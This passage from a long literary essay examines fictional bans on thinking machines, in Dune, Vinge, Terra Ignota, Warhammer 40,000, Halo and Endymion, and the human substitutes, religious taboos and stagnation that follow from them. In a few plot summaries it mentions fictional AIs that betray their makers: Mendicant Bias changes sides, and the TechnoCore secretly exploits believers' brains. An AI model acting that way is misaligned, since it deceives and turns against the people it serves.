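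Turing's agents do the least damage of any force described here. They arrest Case instead of shooting him, and are themselves killed. The AIs they police have reason to complain, since each has a weapon pointed at it, but Wintermute's behaviour is a good reason to keep the weapon there.

Yudkowsky is the only one of these authors who seems to think the ban is worth the harm it causes, and his is the only world where that harm falls entirely on humans. Its citizens live under heavy surveillance and don't know their own history. The secret researchers' friends and colleagues believe a lie about why the researchers retired. Even the Representatives have to decide without hearing the full reasons. Keltham remarks that corrupt Keepers could be steering Civilization through the markets. His main reassurance is that discouraging computer science doesn't look like part of a plan to rule the world,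 which may not satisfy a reader who doesn't already trust the Keepers.

It probably matters that dath ilan acted before anyone had built an AI. Nobody there has to chase a frightened mind through the ice or take an android apart, so Yudkowsky can defend the policy without defending either. *Picard* and the stories by Banks and Edwards begin after the machines have come to life, when enforcing a ban means killing someone the audience may have come to like. But acting early doesn't guarantee a gentle ban. Erewhon had no conscious machines, yet its people are said to have killed half their own population.

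## Who does the thinking once the machines are gone?

After a ban on thinking machines, somebody still has to plot a ship's course, balance the accounts and guess what an enemy will do next. The Erewhonians did without the machines and went back to ferries and pikes. Several other societies keep their starships and use human substitutes, people they have trained, bred, drugged or altered to do the forbidden machines' work.

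The idea of people doing a computer's work has a real precedent. The *Dune* scholar Kara Kennedy points out in *The Softer Side of Dune* (2020) that a "computer" was once a person who solved equations, and that the word came to mean a machine only after 1945. Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that a human computer follows fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The fictional substitutes have more freedom than that in some worlds and far less in others.

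### Mentats and scholiasts

The Mentats of *Dune*, whom Herbert's glossary calls "human computers", do little arithmetic. A Mentat memorises a mass of reports and, when his employer asks, works out what other people are probably planning. When Baron Harkonnen orders his Mentat, Piter de Vries, to function as a Mentat, Piter straightens his body and, in a kind of trance, sets out the enemy's likely moves.

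Kennedy argues that this seemed believable in 1965 because psychologists had recently begun to compare the brain to a computer and to think it capable of more than they had before. Herbert also had a model in his grandmother, who had little schooling but a remarkable memory and a gift for figures. *Dune Genetics*, another essay on Gwern's site, traces the Mentats to savants and geniuses. Herbert added a school that could produce such people on demand.

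Mentat training begins in infancy, and at first the child must not know about it. Paul learns at fifteen that Thufir Hawat, his family's Mentat, has been preparing him for years. His father explains that a potential Mentat must eventually share in the choice of whether to continue, and Paul chooses to. Few of the other human substitutes for machines in these stories get a choice, though Paul may find it hard to imagine refusing after training since infancy.

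The scholiasts in Christopher Ruocchio's Sun Eater novels, which began with *Empire of Silence* (2018), are closer to monks. They are scholars who advise and teach the nobility and practise *apatheia*, a Stoic ideal of keeping emotion from disturbing reason. Their order traces its origins to scientists whom the empire captured from the machine-ruled state it defeated, and the Chantry, the church that enforces the ban, has never quite trusted them. The scholiast Gibson is fond of his pupil Hadrian, despite his training, so he tries to help the boy escape a career in the Chantry. Hadrian's father has Gibson whipped and exiled for it.

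### How Thufir Hawat suspects the wrong person

Hawat, the most experienced Mentat in *Dune*, makes the worst mistake in the book. The traitor in Duke Leto's household is the family doctor, Wellington Yueh, whose wife the Harkonnens have taken. Hawat checks Yueh but clears him because he has Imperial Conditioning, a treatment that supposedly makes a doctor incapable of harming anyone and that everybody in the empire relies on.

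The Harkonnens expected that. Early in the novel, Piter explains to the Baron's nephew that Yueh is the obvious suspect but his conditioning will protect him, so Hawat will need another suspect. They have chosen Lady Jessica, the Duke's partner and Paul's mother. Piter predicts that the audacity of the idea will attract Hawat and preoccupy him until he works less well as a Mentat.

Hawat's men then intercept a fragment of a Harkonnen message. It says that the Duke will never suspect, and that the blow will come "from a beloved hand". Hawat examines the Baron's private seal and correctly judges it genuine.

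Most of Hawat's reasoning is sound. He correctly believes that there is a traitor, that the traitor is close to the Duke and that the Baron really sent the message. He also has reason to suspect Jessica, since she belongs to the Bene Gesserit, who have plans of their own. But he wrongly assumes that nobody can break Suk conditioning and that an enemy's private letter must be honest. Better logic would only have made him more certain of the wrong answer, because he would still have relied on those two assumptions.

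The Duke, who has no Mentat training, rejects the accusation because he knows Jessica. He decides to pretend to believe it, hoping to draw out the real traitor, and Hawat goes on suspecting her. When Jessica confronts Hawat, she calls his "projections of logic onto all affairs" unnatural. She adds that people can easily examine problems outside themselves but have trouble examining their most personal ones. Hawat has just failed to keep an assassin's weapon away from Paul, and he has never liked Jessica's order. At least one of these probably affected his judgment.

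Yueh lets the Harkonnens in, and the Duke dies. Hawat escapes into the desert, still sure that Jessica was to blame, and reflects that the curse of being a Mentat is that "you can't stop analyzing your data". Kennedy reads this as dramatic irony, since Hawat is congratulating himself on seeing things as they are. Baron Harkonnen, who has lost Piter, captures Hawat, the Duke's best analyst, and makes him an adviser. He lets Hawat go on blaming Jessica and secretly gives him a slow poison, with the antidote in his meals.

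A computer given the same reports, and programmed to trust Imperial Conditioning as Hawat does, might well have accused Jessica too. His error is partly one that any reasoner could make when an opponent chooses the evidence. But his resentment and pride are human weaknesses, and they help explain why he holds on to the theory for so long. Real offices of human computers often had separate teams do the same calculation to catch mistakes, but Mentats are so rare and expensive that a duke has only one. The only person who checks his work is the enemy's Mentat, who is looking for ways to mislead him.

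### Drugs and breeding

The navigators of the Spacing Guild find a safe course for their ships more by foresight than by calculation. They take melange, or spice, an addictive drug from the planet Arrakis that prolongs life and, in large doses, gives glimpses of the future. Kennedy notes that Herbert was writing as interest in hallucinogens grew, so he could leave the mechanism vague and trust readers to accept that a drug might open new levels of consciousness.

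The drug also changes the navigators' bodies. In *Dune*, Paul asks his father whether they stay hidden because they have mutated and no longer look human, and the Duke doesn't know. *Dune Messiah* introduces a navigator named Edric, who floats in a tank of orange gas and has finned feet and huge, webbed hands.

No emperor can govern without ships, so the Guild has become one of the empire's great powers. But its navigators can't stop taking spice, so anyone who controls the supply controls them. At the end of *Dune*, Paul threatens to destroy all the spice on Arrakis. The Guild's agents can see that he means it and send home the fleet that had come to fight him.

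The Bene Gesserit train as thoroughly as the Mentats, but they also try to breed better minds. Kennedy matches their skills to the machines they replace. Truthsayers, who hear lies in a speaker's voice, do the work of lie detectors. The order's Reverend Mothers can recall the lives of their female ancestors, which serves as an archive in place of computer memory. The order has arranged births for some ninety generations to try to produce the Kwisatz Haderach, a man who can see across space and time in ways the women can't.

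The plan required Jessica to have a daughter, who would marry the Baron's heir. She loved the Duke, who wanted a son, so she had Paul instead. An essay in The Eyebrow (2024), a student magazine, takes this as Herbert's argument against eugenics, because love makes people too unpredictable to breed to a plan. The plot only partly supports this, since Paul does have the powers the Bene Gesserit wanted, a generation early. But they lose control of him, and he seizes the throne and sets off a war that kills billions. The Bene Gesserit bred something like what people who fear thinking machines often have in mind, a mind more powerful than its makers that doesn't share their plans.

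### Servitors

In *Warhammer 40,000*, the substitutes for thinking machines don't need to be clever, and most of them have no choice about serving. A servitor is a human body with machine parts and a brain that the priests of the Adeptus Mechanicus have wiped. The priests grow some of these bodies in vats and take others from condemned criminals. Servitors carry loads, fire weapons and tend machinery, and some spend their lives wired into a ship's controls.

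Servitors are poor at anything that needs thought. In one edition of the game's rules, servitors without a technical specialist to supervise them may fall into "mindlock" and do nothing for a turn. A modest computer would be more reliable, but the Imperium uses brains because its law bans thinking machines and allows the use of people who can no longer think. Its officials can obey the ban and still do to a prisoner what its founders feared machines would do to everyone.

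The game's designers describe the Imperium as the cruellest regime imaginable in their introduction to the setting, so they aren't recommending any of this. The servitors are some of the best evidence of that cruelty, but they also reflect a real feature of such bans. If a society prohibits one way of doing a job but still insists that the job be done, the burden falls on whoever is least able to refuse.

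### Focus

Vernor Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) depicts a similar situation without any ban. It is set thousands of years before *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in the region of the galaxy where physics rules out machine intelligence. The characters know that people tried for millennia to build AI and failed, but they don't know why. They count it among the "Failed Dreams".

One society, the Emergents, has found an alternative in Focus, an induced obsession with a single speciality. Their technicians produce it with a virus that once ravaged their home world and can live in the brain. They use a device like a medical scanner to make the virus release chemicals in chosen places. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, the novelist Jo Walton (2011) describes Focused people who pilot, translate or run automation and ignore everything else. They are slaves, and their owners call them "zipheads".

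Douglas Muir (1999) described what Focus can and can't do in *Vinge's Focus Virus*, an online discussion from the month the novel came out. A Focused guard could watch a bank of screens for sixteen hours a day without his attention slipping. Focus suits programmers and engineers but not politicians or most managers. Its victims can barely feed themselves, and a Focused mother would let her child starve while she finished her program. Technicians can add a second obsession, obedience. Reversing the process may destroy the victim's memories or kill them.

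Another reader in Muir's discussion, Tony Zbaraschuk, replied that Focus lets people use their full ability but doesn't take them beyond it, and that a Focused researcher can easily get lost on the wrong track. He pointed out that the Emergents never notice they have been discovered by the Spiders, the aliens they are secretly watching. Their translators are obsessed with communication and don't think about its implications. This resembles Hawat's failure, since in both cases a ruler has an expert who works brilliantly on the question at hand but nobody who asks whether it is the right question.

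The Spiders have been using the translators to work against the Emergents. Ezr Vinh tells one of the translators, a linguist named Trixia Bonsol whom he loves, that she is a human being and not a machine, and she seems not to hear. A few seconds later she looks up in surprise and asks, "Really? I'm not a machine?" A reader commenting on Walton's essay attributes the delay to a Spider on the planet, who is talking through her and until that moment had thought she was a translation device.

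Focus tempts the novel's hero as well as its villains. Pham Nuwen has spent his life trying to build an interstellar civilisation that won't collapse, and he thinks Focus could finally make it possible. Alex Groce, a computer scientist, writes that the impossibility of AI is a sorrow in the novel and tempts Pham to consider "monstrous means". Pham gives up the idea after he learns more about the victims, and sets out to free every Focused person the Emergents hold. Walton writes in another essay, *A Finite Future* (2011), that the harm is too great. Vinge keeps the choice difficult by letting Focus work, so Pham has to give up his empire to reject it.

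Muir thought Focus would be acceptable if people volunteered for it. He knew researchers and artists who would take a year or two of it if they had a decent chance of coming out intact, and he argued that any business or country that used Focus would beat its rivals. He wanted to vaccinate the public before allowing volunteers. A third reader compared volunteering to spending six months on an Alaskan fishing boat, which is also dangerous and unpleasant but still attracts workers.

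But Muir's point about competition weakens his case for volunteers. If firms with Focused engineers always win, other firms will soon want them too, and Walton expects employers to hire only people who will use Focus "voluntarily". Nancy Lebovitz, also writing in 1999, imagined a society in which each family gives up a child or two to support the rest. Focus also differs from work on a fishing boat, because a fisherman who changes his mind in the third month is miserable but still knows what he wants, while a Focused volunteer who likes to obey may no longer be able to want to leave.

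### Set-sets

Ada Palmer's Terra Ignota novels (2016–2021) are set in 2454, in a rich and peaceful world that has plenty of computers and no ban like Dune's. People called set-sets manage the traffic of flying cars, which can circle the globe in about four hours. Their guardians raised them from early childhood to take in computer data directly through the nervous system. A group called the Nurturists wants to ban the practice because the children can't consent and can't later grow into anything else. The dispute has led to riots.

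The set-sets don't regard themselves as victims, which makes their case harder than that of the servitors or the Focused. A Nurturist can reply that people are bound to approve of an upbringing that shaped everything they value, but that is true of nearly everybody. Palmer seems to want readers to notice this. In answers collected in Ex Urbe's *From Ada’s AMA*, she says she based the riots on the Reformation, when Protestants and Catholics kidnapped one another's children and justified it by equating an upbringing in the wrong faith with murder. She also mentions the philosopher Montaigne, whose father had him speak only Latin as a small child, as a model for another strangely educated character.

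Palmer told the blogger mrissa in 2016 that the set-sets' "seeming inhumanity" makes it especially easy for people to see them as other. People who pity set-sets may therefore treat them no better than people who use them do. Still, growing a child's nerves around a machine is more permanent than teaching the child only Latin, since that child can learn French later. A more permanent change gives a stronger reason to wait until the person can decide.

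Set-sets were used to choose assassination targets as well as to manage traffic. FoAM's *Seven Surrenders*, a page of reading notes on the second novel, quotes a detective's account of what happened after the car network began using set-sets 244 years earlier. Set-sets with access to the transit computers could identify people whose deaths would ease a political crisis or benefit a particular Hive, one of the voluntary nations that have replaced countries. Three Hives secretly shared this ability and used it to kill 2,204 people, about nine a year. The long peace depended partly on those deaths.

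### Who gains, and what happens to human dignity

Whoever controls a human substitute for thinking machines can gain the same hold over other people that the machines' owners had before the Butlerian Jihad. The three Hives gained a hidden power over everyone else, and the Emergents rule three planets with the help of the Focused. Kennedy quotes the critic David Miller's remark that all the major power brokers in *Dune* need a Mentat. An ordinary farmer on Arrakis will never have one. Computers can become cheap enough for almost anyone to own, but a Mentat takes many years to train and nobody can copy him, so a ban may leave fewer people with access to calculation than before.

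But people are harder to control than machines. Jessica disobeyed the Bene Gesserit. Anne Reynolt had once been the Emergent leader's greatest adversary, according to Kirkus Reviews, and the Emergents enslaved and Focused her because she would otherwise have kept fighting him. Rulers who want a person to be as dependable as a machine have to destroy the person's ability to refuse, as the Imperium does with its servitors.

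There is still a good case that the disciplines in *Dune* are real achievements. Kennedy compares the empire after the Jihad to someone who loses one of the five senses and sharpens the others. In her reading, the novel explores how far people could develop themselves without machines, and the most impressive example is the Bene Gesserit, women who excel at almost everything they attempt. When a sandslide buries Jessica, she slows her body until she hardly needs air. Paul and Jessica carry these abilities with them into the desert and survive there largely because of them.

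One way to judge a discipline is by whether anyone would want it if the machines were legal. Many people would like a Mentat's memory or Jessica's self-control for their own sake, much as people still play chess although computers play it better. Some of Vinge's readers would have tried Focus, but no one would choose to be a servitor. By this standard, the Mentats and the Bene Gesserit benefit from their training and don't just replace machines, even if only a small elite ever gets the chance.

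People can also use the same skills to take away others' freedom. The Bene Gesserit value self-command, but they spend much of their time taking it away from other people. Kennedy notes the irony that they test whether a person can rise above instinct, yet use the Voice, a way of speaking that makes listeners obey before they can think.

The rebels of the Butlerian Jihad held that "Man may not be replaced", but this principle still allows people to be used in place of machines. The Baron calls Piter "it" when introducing him to his nephew: "It has been trained and conditioned to perform certain duties." Jessica, who is far kinder, tells Hawat that people tolerate his way of thinking because it is useful, a justification that would apply equally to a calculator. If the forbidden machines would have had no feelings, a world that makes servitors instead has added suffering. If they would have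 been conscious, the ban spares them from slavery but doesn't help the people who take their place.

Whether a substitute keeps any dignity therefore depends mostly on the people around him. Duke Leto treats Hawat as an old friend and accepts or rejects his advice. The Baron uses an antidote to keep him alive and working. At the end of the novel, Hawat learns that he was wrong about Jessica. Paul's defeated enemies have given Hawat a poisoned needle and sent him to Paul. Paul guesses this and offers Hawat his own life in return for his years of service. Hawat refuses to use the needle and dies in Paul's arms.

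## Why is the ban so often a religious commandment?

Nobody in *Dune* campaigns to repeal the ban, even though a computer could do part of a Mentat's job far more cheaply. People know the ban as scripture, and Paul can recite it at fifteen. This is strange in a society that travels between the stars, especially since its rulers aren't devout. According to Herbert's appendix on religion, reproduced on wtf.tw, the ruling class and the Guild are agnostics who regard religion as a puppet show that keeps the populace docile.

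Many fictional bans are ordinary laws or treaties, as in *Neuromancer*, *Mass Effect* and *Picard*. The religious ones are mostly very old. The commandment in *Dune* has lasted more than ten thousand years, while the Federation's ban in *Picard* lasts fourteen years. An author who needs a rule to last for millennia has a practical reason to make it scripture, since readers know of religious rules that old but can name few such statutes. The Mercatoria in *The Algebraist* has also kept its ban for thousands of years, but it needs a department of hunters to do so.

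### A Bible written by a committee

In Herbert's appendix, the Orange Catholic Bible begins as an effort to make peace between religions. After the Butlerian Jihad, religious leaders met with encouragement from the Guild and the Bene Gesserit. They found that all their religions shared at least one commandment, "Thou shall not disfigure the soul", and set up a Commission of Ecumenical Translators. Its 121 delegates, representing every faith with more than a million followers, met on a neutral island on Earth and quickly agreed that no religion should keep claiming to have the only true revelation.

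The rest of the commission's work took seven years. Rumours about which texts the delegates were comparing set off riots. The violence became much worse when the commission announced that it was making a single book, free of the "pathological symptoms" of earlier religion. Historians in Herbert's world put the deaths at eighty million, though he adds that the figure can't be precise. Congregations recalled twenty delegates, and another delegate stole a spaceship and flew it into the sun.

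The finished Bible spread calmly at first, but after the delegates went home, mobs lynched eighteen of them within two months, and fifty-three more withdrew their support within a year. Critics blamed the book on "the hubris of reason" and complained of its seductive interest in logic. The rebels had made similar complaints about the machines. Others issued revisions that catered to popular bigotry. Even so, the book was everywhere ninety generations later.

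The appendix doesn't explain how the commandment against thinking machines got into this Bible. Herbert writes in the glossary only that it was the Jihad's chief commandment and that it remains in the book. He gives a different line, "Thou shalt not disfigure the soul," as the book's supreme commandment. The LitCharts study guide to the novel interprets that line as an expression of the fear of thinking machines. Many people may have understood it that way after the Jihad, but the delegates found it in existing religions, so it probably had an older meaning.

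The most likely explanation is that the machine rule was easy to agree on. The delegates represented people who had just destroyed the machines, and none of them had to give up a doctrine to include it. Alternatively, the bigots, rather than the peacemakers, may have added it in the later revisions.

The commission's chairman, Toure Bomoko, later admitted that creating new symbols had been a mistake. He warned that "symbols endure when their meaning is lost". The translators had also written, in a commentary published with the Bible, that teaching religion by rules and rote is largely a hoax. Paul's recitation suggests that the commandment was taught by rote anyway. The Reverend Mother who hears it knows a reason for the rule, but she is speaking in private, and her order privately denies being religious.

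O'Reilly argues that Herbert thought science could become a religion too. If so, the move from machines to scripture may be a smaller change than it looks. People who had followed a machine's instructions could now follow a book's, still without judging for themselves.

### The Chantry

In the Sun Eater novels, a church hunts forbidden machines. Hadrian, the narrator of Ruocchio's *Empire of Silence*, describes the artificial minds called daimons as "forbidden by holiest law". The Holy Terran Chantry enforces that law across the Sollan Empire, about twenty thousand years from now. According to Literary Coconut's *A review of Empire of Silence; uniquely derivative* (2022), the Chantry worships the ruined Earth and is committed to preventing another machine uprising, and its Inquisition questions suspects brutally.

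The religion seems to have grown out of guilt as well as fear. In Baen's *The Shadow of the Empire*, the opening chapter of a later novel, Hadrian remembers a foreign prince telling him, "Your ancestors did not worship the Earth until they burned her."

The Chantry also decides which technologies the noble houses may own. Hadrian's father has camera drones watching his castle, and Hadrian learns to fly a shuttle. The scholiasts, the scholars who do the work of the forbidden thinking machines, aren't allowed even the machinery that the nobles have, because of an ancient charge of heresy. Hadrian's tutor therefore lives among heaps of paper books. He probably couldn't build a daimon from a nobleman's drone, so the restriction looks more like a way to control a distrusted order than a safeguard against daimons.

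### The Covenant

The Covenant, an alliance in *Halo*, bases its ban on a real event that it understands very little about. The Forerunners, whom it worships as gods, built the AI Mendicant Bias to help them fight the Flood, a parasite that threatened to consume all life in the galaxy, but the AI changed sides. TV Tropes calls this the one part of the story that the Covenant got right, and dates the ban to very early in the alliance's history.

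The Covenant remembers the traitor accurately but has forgotten what the war was about. Its members believe that lighting the Halo rings, huge structures the Forerunners left behind, will turn the faithful into gods. The rings are weapons that the Forerunners built to starve the Flood by killing every thinking creature it could feed on, so lighting them would kill the Covenant too.

They are inconsistent even about AI. In *Halo 2* (2004), they revere Guilty Spark, the AI caretaker of one of the rings, as an oracle because the Forerunners made it. The Forerunners also made the traitor Mendicant Bias, and in Joseph Staten's novel *Halo: Contact Harvest* (2007), the oracle enshrined in the Covenant's own capital is a surviving part of it. Anyone who still remembered the practical reason for the ban, that a powerful AI may change sides, would have been more suspicious of an ancient AI whose loyalties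 were unknown.

### The Pax

Dan Simmons's *Endymion* (1996) and *The Rise of Endymion* (1997) are set in a future where a revived Catholic Church governs most of humanity through the Pax, its state and military arm. The Church condemns AIs, which tried to destroy humanity about three centuries earlier. The Church owes its power to the cruciform, a parasite that fuses with a believer's body and brings the believer back from death.

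The Church's leaders know that resurrection only works properly with help from the TechnoCore, the civilisation of AIs they condemn in public. In return, the AIs use the cruciforms to draw on believers' brains for their own computing. Most of the clergy know nothing about this.

The ban probably helps keep the bargain secret, since nobody else is allowed to deal with AIs and find out. It also gives the leaders a respectable reason to persecute an enemy. The Pax hunts a girl named Aenea, whose father was an artificial personality living in a human body. The Church can present the hunt as defending humanity from a child of the machines, though the AIs themselves want her caught because she can free people from the cruciform.

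The leaders of the Covenant and the Pax both break the ban they preach, but it survives in both worlds because ordinary believers keep obeying it.

### What a taboo adds to a law

To enforce a law against thinking machines, someone has to decide what a thinking machine is. *Mass Effect*'s officials have to look for a blue box, and the Turing Registry has to know when an AI is getting smarter. A taboo is easy to enforce because people police themselves. A believer who feels that such machines are unclean can avoid the question of what counts as one by staying well away from anything doubtful. In *Dune Messiah*, Alia's fencing machine has an air of vice, though nobody thinks it will enslave anyone.

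Making the ban a religious commandment does not remove the hard cases. In the Sun Eater novels, the Chantry still has to decide whether a nobleman may have a new drone. Priests now make this technical judgment instead of engineers, and they may know less about drones and have more to gain from the answer.

A taboo can also remain useful after people forget the reasons for it. The anthropologists Joseph and Natalie Henrich studied food taboos in Fijian villages and reported in 2010 that pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid moray eels, sharks and several other sea creatures, the ones most likely to carry dangerous toxins. Few of the women could explain the taboos in terms of toxins. Such a rule protects people who don't know about the danger, and a commandment might protect the people of *Dune* in the same way.

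But people in Fiji went on eating the wrong fish and getting sick, so taboos that worked had a chance to spread. A society that has destroyed all its thinking machines has no such experience to show whether its rule is too broad or aimed at the wrong danger.

The most important difference is how people react when keeping the rule means giving up a lot. Psychologists call a value sacred, or protected, if people refuse to trade it for ordinary goods such as money or convenience. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) tested how observers judge someone who considers such a trade. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In one version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the other, two boys needed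 a transplant but only one liver was available. The researchers also varied what Robert chose, and whether he decided quickly and easily or agonised for a long time.

Participants thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two boys, but worse of him for it when he had to choose between Johnny and the money. They judged him most harshly if he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital, but long thought counted against him even when he saved Johnny. Better equipment and doctors might have saved other patients, so he had a reason to deliberate, but participants apparently felt that a decent person wouldn't need to.

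The experiment used a short invented story about a child's life, and a ban on a technology might not provoke the same feelings. If it did, an official who asked how many patients a medical computer could save would lose people's trust. That would help protect the ban from being gradually abandoned, as the network rule was in *Battlestar Galactica*. The fleet gave up that rule because networks were useful and forty quiet years had made the danger seem remote. A captain who thought networks were sinful would have kept the rule despite the lost efficiency, and would have survived the attack.

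In Robert Evans's novel *After the Revolution*, the Heavenly Kingdom is a fundamentalist state that forbids AI even in war, according to TV Tropes. Its enemies can therefore jam its drones, which fall out of the sky, and this helps stop the Kingdom from expanding. The Kingdom keeps the ban anyway and learns to run its drones on living brains.

People typically take a similar way out with protected values, the ones they call absolute. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people accepted exceptions to such values once they had thought of counterexamples, or when the harm was small and unlikely. People may hold a sacred rule less firmly than they say, and may find it easier to rename an exception than to argue for it, as the priests of *Warhammer 40,000* do with their machine spirits.

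### Torondo and the Butlerians

In *Sisterhood of Dune* and its sequel, *Mentats of Dune* (2014), Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson show how a sacred ban can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Eighty years after the last machine armies fell, Manford Torondo leads a movement of millions who call themselves Butlerians, and he is good at exploiting their religious fears.

Torondo wants to rid humanity of convenient technology in general, not just thinking machines. He then turns on the Mentats, who are learning to do without computers. He forces Gilbertus Albans, the head of their school, to serve as his adviser. Some of the school's students are among the loudest fanatics. When Albans refuses to make his Mentats swear an oath to the movement, the Butlerians invade the school, expose him as a former machine sympathiser and execute him.

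Torondo is right to suspect Albans, who has been hiding the robot Erasmus, the murderer of Serena Butler's child. The Butlerians are also right about the Sisterhood, whose leaders secretly use computers to keep their breeding records, as members who sympathise with Torondo suspect. Because the fanatics' suspicions are correct, the two novels are a less simple attack on fanaticism.

The mob is right but ineffective. It kills the man who ran the best alternative to computers, while Erasmus, the worst surviving machine, escapes from the school with the emperor's sister. The Sisterhood later recovers its computers. An investigator who wanted to find Erasmus would have searched the school quietly. Torondo wanted an oath, which tests loyalty to him and would have caught an honest Mentat with scruples as easily as someone hiding a robot.

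Torondo also uses the commandment in a struggle for power. His main opponent, Josef Venport, has a near-monopoly on space travel, and the Butlerians keep interfering with his business. Venport responds by paying a hidden group of scientists, all with grudges against the movement, to salvage and improve the machinery that once carried the Titans' brains. The campaign against dangerous technology has therefore given Venport a reason to fund more of it. Emperor Salvador fears Torondo's following, and the emperor's young niece dies in a riot that Torondo stirs up.

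Ruocchio's Chantry extends its rule in a similar way. According to Highmatter Books' page for *Victim of Changes*, a short story in the series, every imperial citizen knows that mixing human flesh with machinery is an abomination. The offence is so serious that the accused gets a sentencing hearing but no trial, so nobody has a chance to argue that a person with a mechanical implant is very different from a machine that rules a state.

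People also have to keep their doubts about the rule private. Hadrian learns from Abiatha, the old priest who tends his family's altar, that even priests have doubts. He learns from Abiatha's superiors to hide his own, because they count as heresy. Literary Coconut reads the Chantry as a comment on religions whose followers hear only what the religion tells them. A believer in such a society would have no way to find out whether the ban was completely justified or completely pointless.

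### Why Erewhon calmed down

Erewhon's ban began as violently as any of these, but its people had lost most of their anger about two centuries before the narrator arrives, and they keep the broken machines in a museum. One reason may be that the ban was never sacred. The two sides haggled for years over a laundry mangle before agreeing how many years back the ban should reach, and bargaining like that over a commandment would have seemed a betrayal.

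The Erewhonians also remember the reasons for their ban. Their scholars still know the professor's treatise and the reply to it, so the country could reopen the question.

Time may explain as much as religion does about how fiercely people enforce a ban. Torondo's riots happen eighty years after a war, while the Erewhonians took two or three hundred years to calm down. A sacred rule can evidently lose force too. In Frank Herbert's own novels, set thousands of years later, the commandment is still scripture, but no mobs hunt for computers and the Ixians sell their questionable machines openly.

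The Chantry's hostility to thinking machines has not faded, even though its ban is far older than Erewhon's. This is probably because it has inquisitors, who need suspects, and because its authority depends on the danger they are looking for. Erewhon has no inquisitors, only a law that hardly anyone breaks, though the magistrate's hatred of the narrator's watch suggests that some of the old hostility remains.

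## Do worlds without thinking machines stand still?

The commandment in *Dune* is more than ten thousand years old, and the society that obeys it has hardly changed since. The family of Shaddam IV, the emperor when the novel opens, took the throne twenty years after the Butlerian Jihad ended, and his nobles still fight with knives. The Imperium in *Warhammer 40,000* has also lasted about ten thousand years. Its engineers copy old designs and treat invention as heresy. A reader might conclude from these two worlds that a civilisation without thinking machines stops progressing.

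The ban could cause stagnation if inventors need computers, but there are at least three other possible causes. People who control the machines' replacements may block anything that threatens their monopoly. The fear that led to the ban may have spread to research of every kind. Or the rulers may benefit from the present order and would preserve it with or without a ban.

A society can also stand still in one respect but not in others. It may stop inventing, stop changing its politics or stop improving its people's lives. Erewhon has medieval technology because its law forbids all inventions, yet its people look healthier than any the narrator has met.

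### The empire of *Dune*

DiTommaso argues that the Jihad brought the empire's technology to a "specialized and codified halt". An index lists the acceptable machines, the Guild keeps higher mathematics largely to itself, almost nobody works on atomic energy, and people still describe their devices in terms thousands of years old.

Herbert's warriors, however, went back to knives because of an invention, the personal shield, and not because of the ban on thinking machines. Shields stop bullets but let a slow blade through, and a laser that hits a shield can set off an explosion big enough to kill the person who fired it.

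The ban didn't create the nobility either. DiTommaso points out in a note that in the years just after the Jihad, the Landsraad, the assembly of noble houses, had already been meeting for 2,000 years. The nobles' order therefore long predated the ban, though the ban may have helped preserve it.

The evidence against the Guild is better. It has a monopoly on travel between the stars and controls much of the empire's banking, and it helped put Shaddam on the throne in return for his promise to keep the spice flowing. Its navigators use their glimpses of the future to avoid risk. Near the end of the novel, Paul reflects that they always chose "the clear, safe course that leads ever downward into stagnation". A computer that could steer a starship would ruin them, so they have a strong motive to support the commandment. The ban is therefore hard to separate from the monopoly, since it protects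 the Guild from competitors and has the Guild as one of its most powerful supporters.

Emperor Shaddam also punishes improvements that involve no machines. Duke Leto has been training soldiers who may soon match the Sardaukar, the elite troops on whom Shaddam's power depends, so Shaddam lends Sardaukar to the Harkonnens to destroy Leto. Other dukes would have learned from this to keep any ideas for improving their armies to themselves. Poorer people have few chances to change anything. DiTommaso thinks it unlikely that a peasant on Arrakis would ever have enough money to leave the planet.

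A general fear of research seems less important in *Dune*. The Ixians sell new devices, and the Tleilaxu, a secretive people who trade in biological products, make artificial eyes and grow copies of the dead. Customers buy these goods even though they find them distasteful.

*Paul's Empire*, an essay on imperialism in the novel, objects that DiTommaso's account of its history is too deterministic and leaves the characters no agency. The essay has a point, since Shaddam and the navigators could have chosen otherwise. Herbert also may not have thought through the ten thousand years in much detail. Shaddam is the eighty-first emperor of his line, so the average reign would be about 127 years. According to DiTommaso, Willis McNelly, the editor of *The Dune Encyclopedia*, raised the emperors' lifespans with Herbert, who replied that the contradictions had not occurred to him.

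### Leto's Peace and the Scattering

In *God Emperor of Dune*, Paul's son Leto II deliberately holds humanity still. Throughout his long reign he keeps a monopoly on spice and space travel and allows no religion but his own. In a passage that Gwern quotes, the soldier Duncan Idaho asks Leto whether there is a frontier where he could escape this. Leto tells him he may go, but there is no place to hide. People still settle new planets, he says, and "we grow, but we do not separate."

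The study guide SuperSummary explains "Leto's Peace" as a lesson. Leto believes people learn only by suffering, so he makes them live under a tyrant for so long that their descendants will resist tyranny by instinct. He also breeds a line of people, beginning with Siona, whom nobody can see through foresight, and then arranges his own assassination.

Leto also wanted to guard against the machines in Siona's vision, which hunt down the last humans. He chose to make people so widely scattered and so hard to find that no single enemy could reach them all, rather than try a stricter ban. Apparently he didn't expect the commandment to hold forever.

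His death brings chaos and famine, and trillions of people leave for unknown space in what historians later call the Scattering. By *Heretics of Dune*, the Ixians' navigation machines have broken the Guild's monopoly. The Tleilaxu have learned to grow spice in tanks, so Arrakis is no longer its only source.

As far as the novels show, nobody repealed the commandment before any of this happened. Humanity started moving again when a ruler died, which suggests that he had held it back more than the ban had. But the ban may also have played a part, because the navigation machine probably breaks the commandment. If the Ixians had built one openly ten thousand years earlier, the Guild might never have become so powerful. The tank-grown spice is better evidence against blaming the ban. Making it required no thinking machine, so the commandment can't explain why people depended on one desert planet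 for so long.

The Ixians' history also suggests that a society can stagnate even when a ban has little effect on it. They took the commandment less seriously than almost anyone, yet by the time of *Heretics* the Bene Gesserit consider them a failing power. Ix has become a bureaucracy, and its workshops have produced no great invention for centuries.

### The Imperium's old designs

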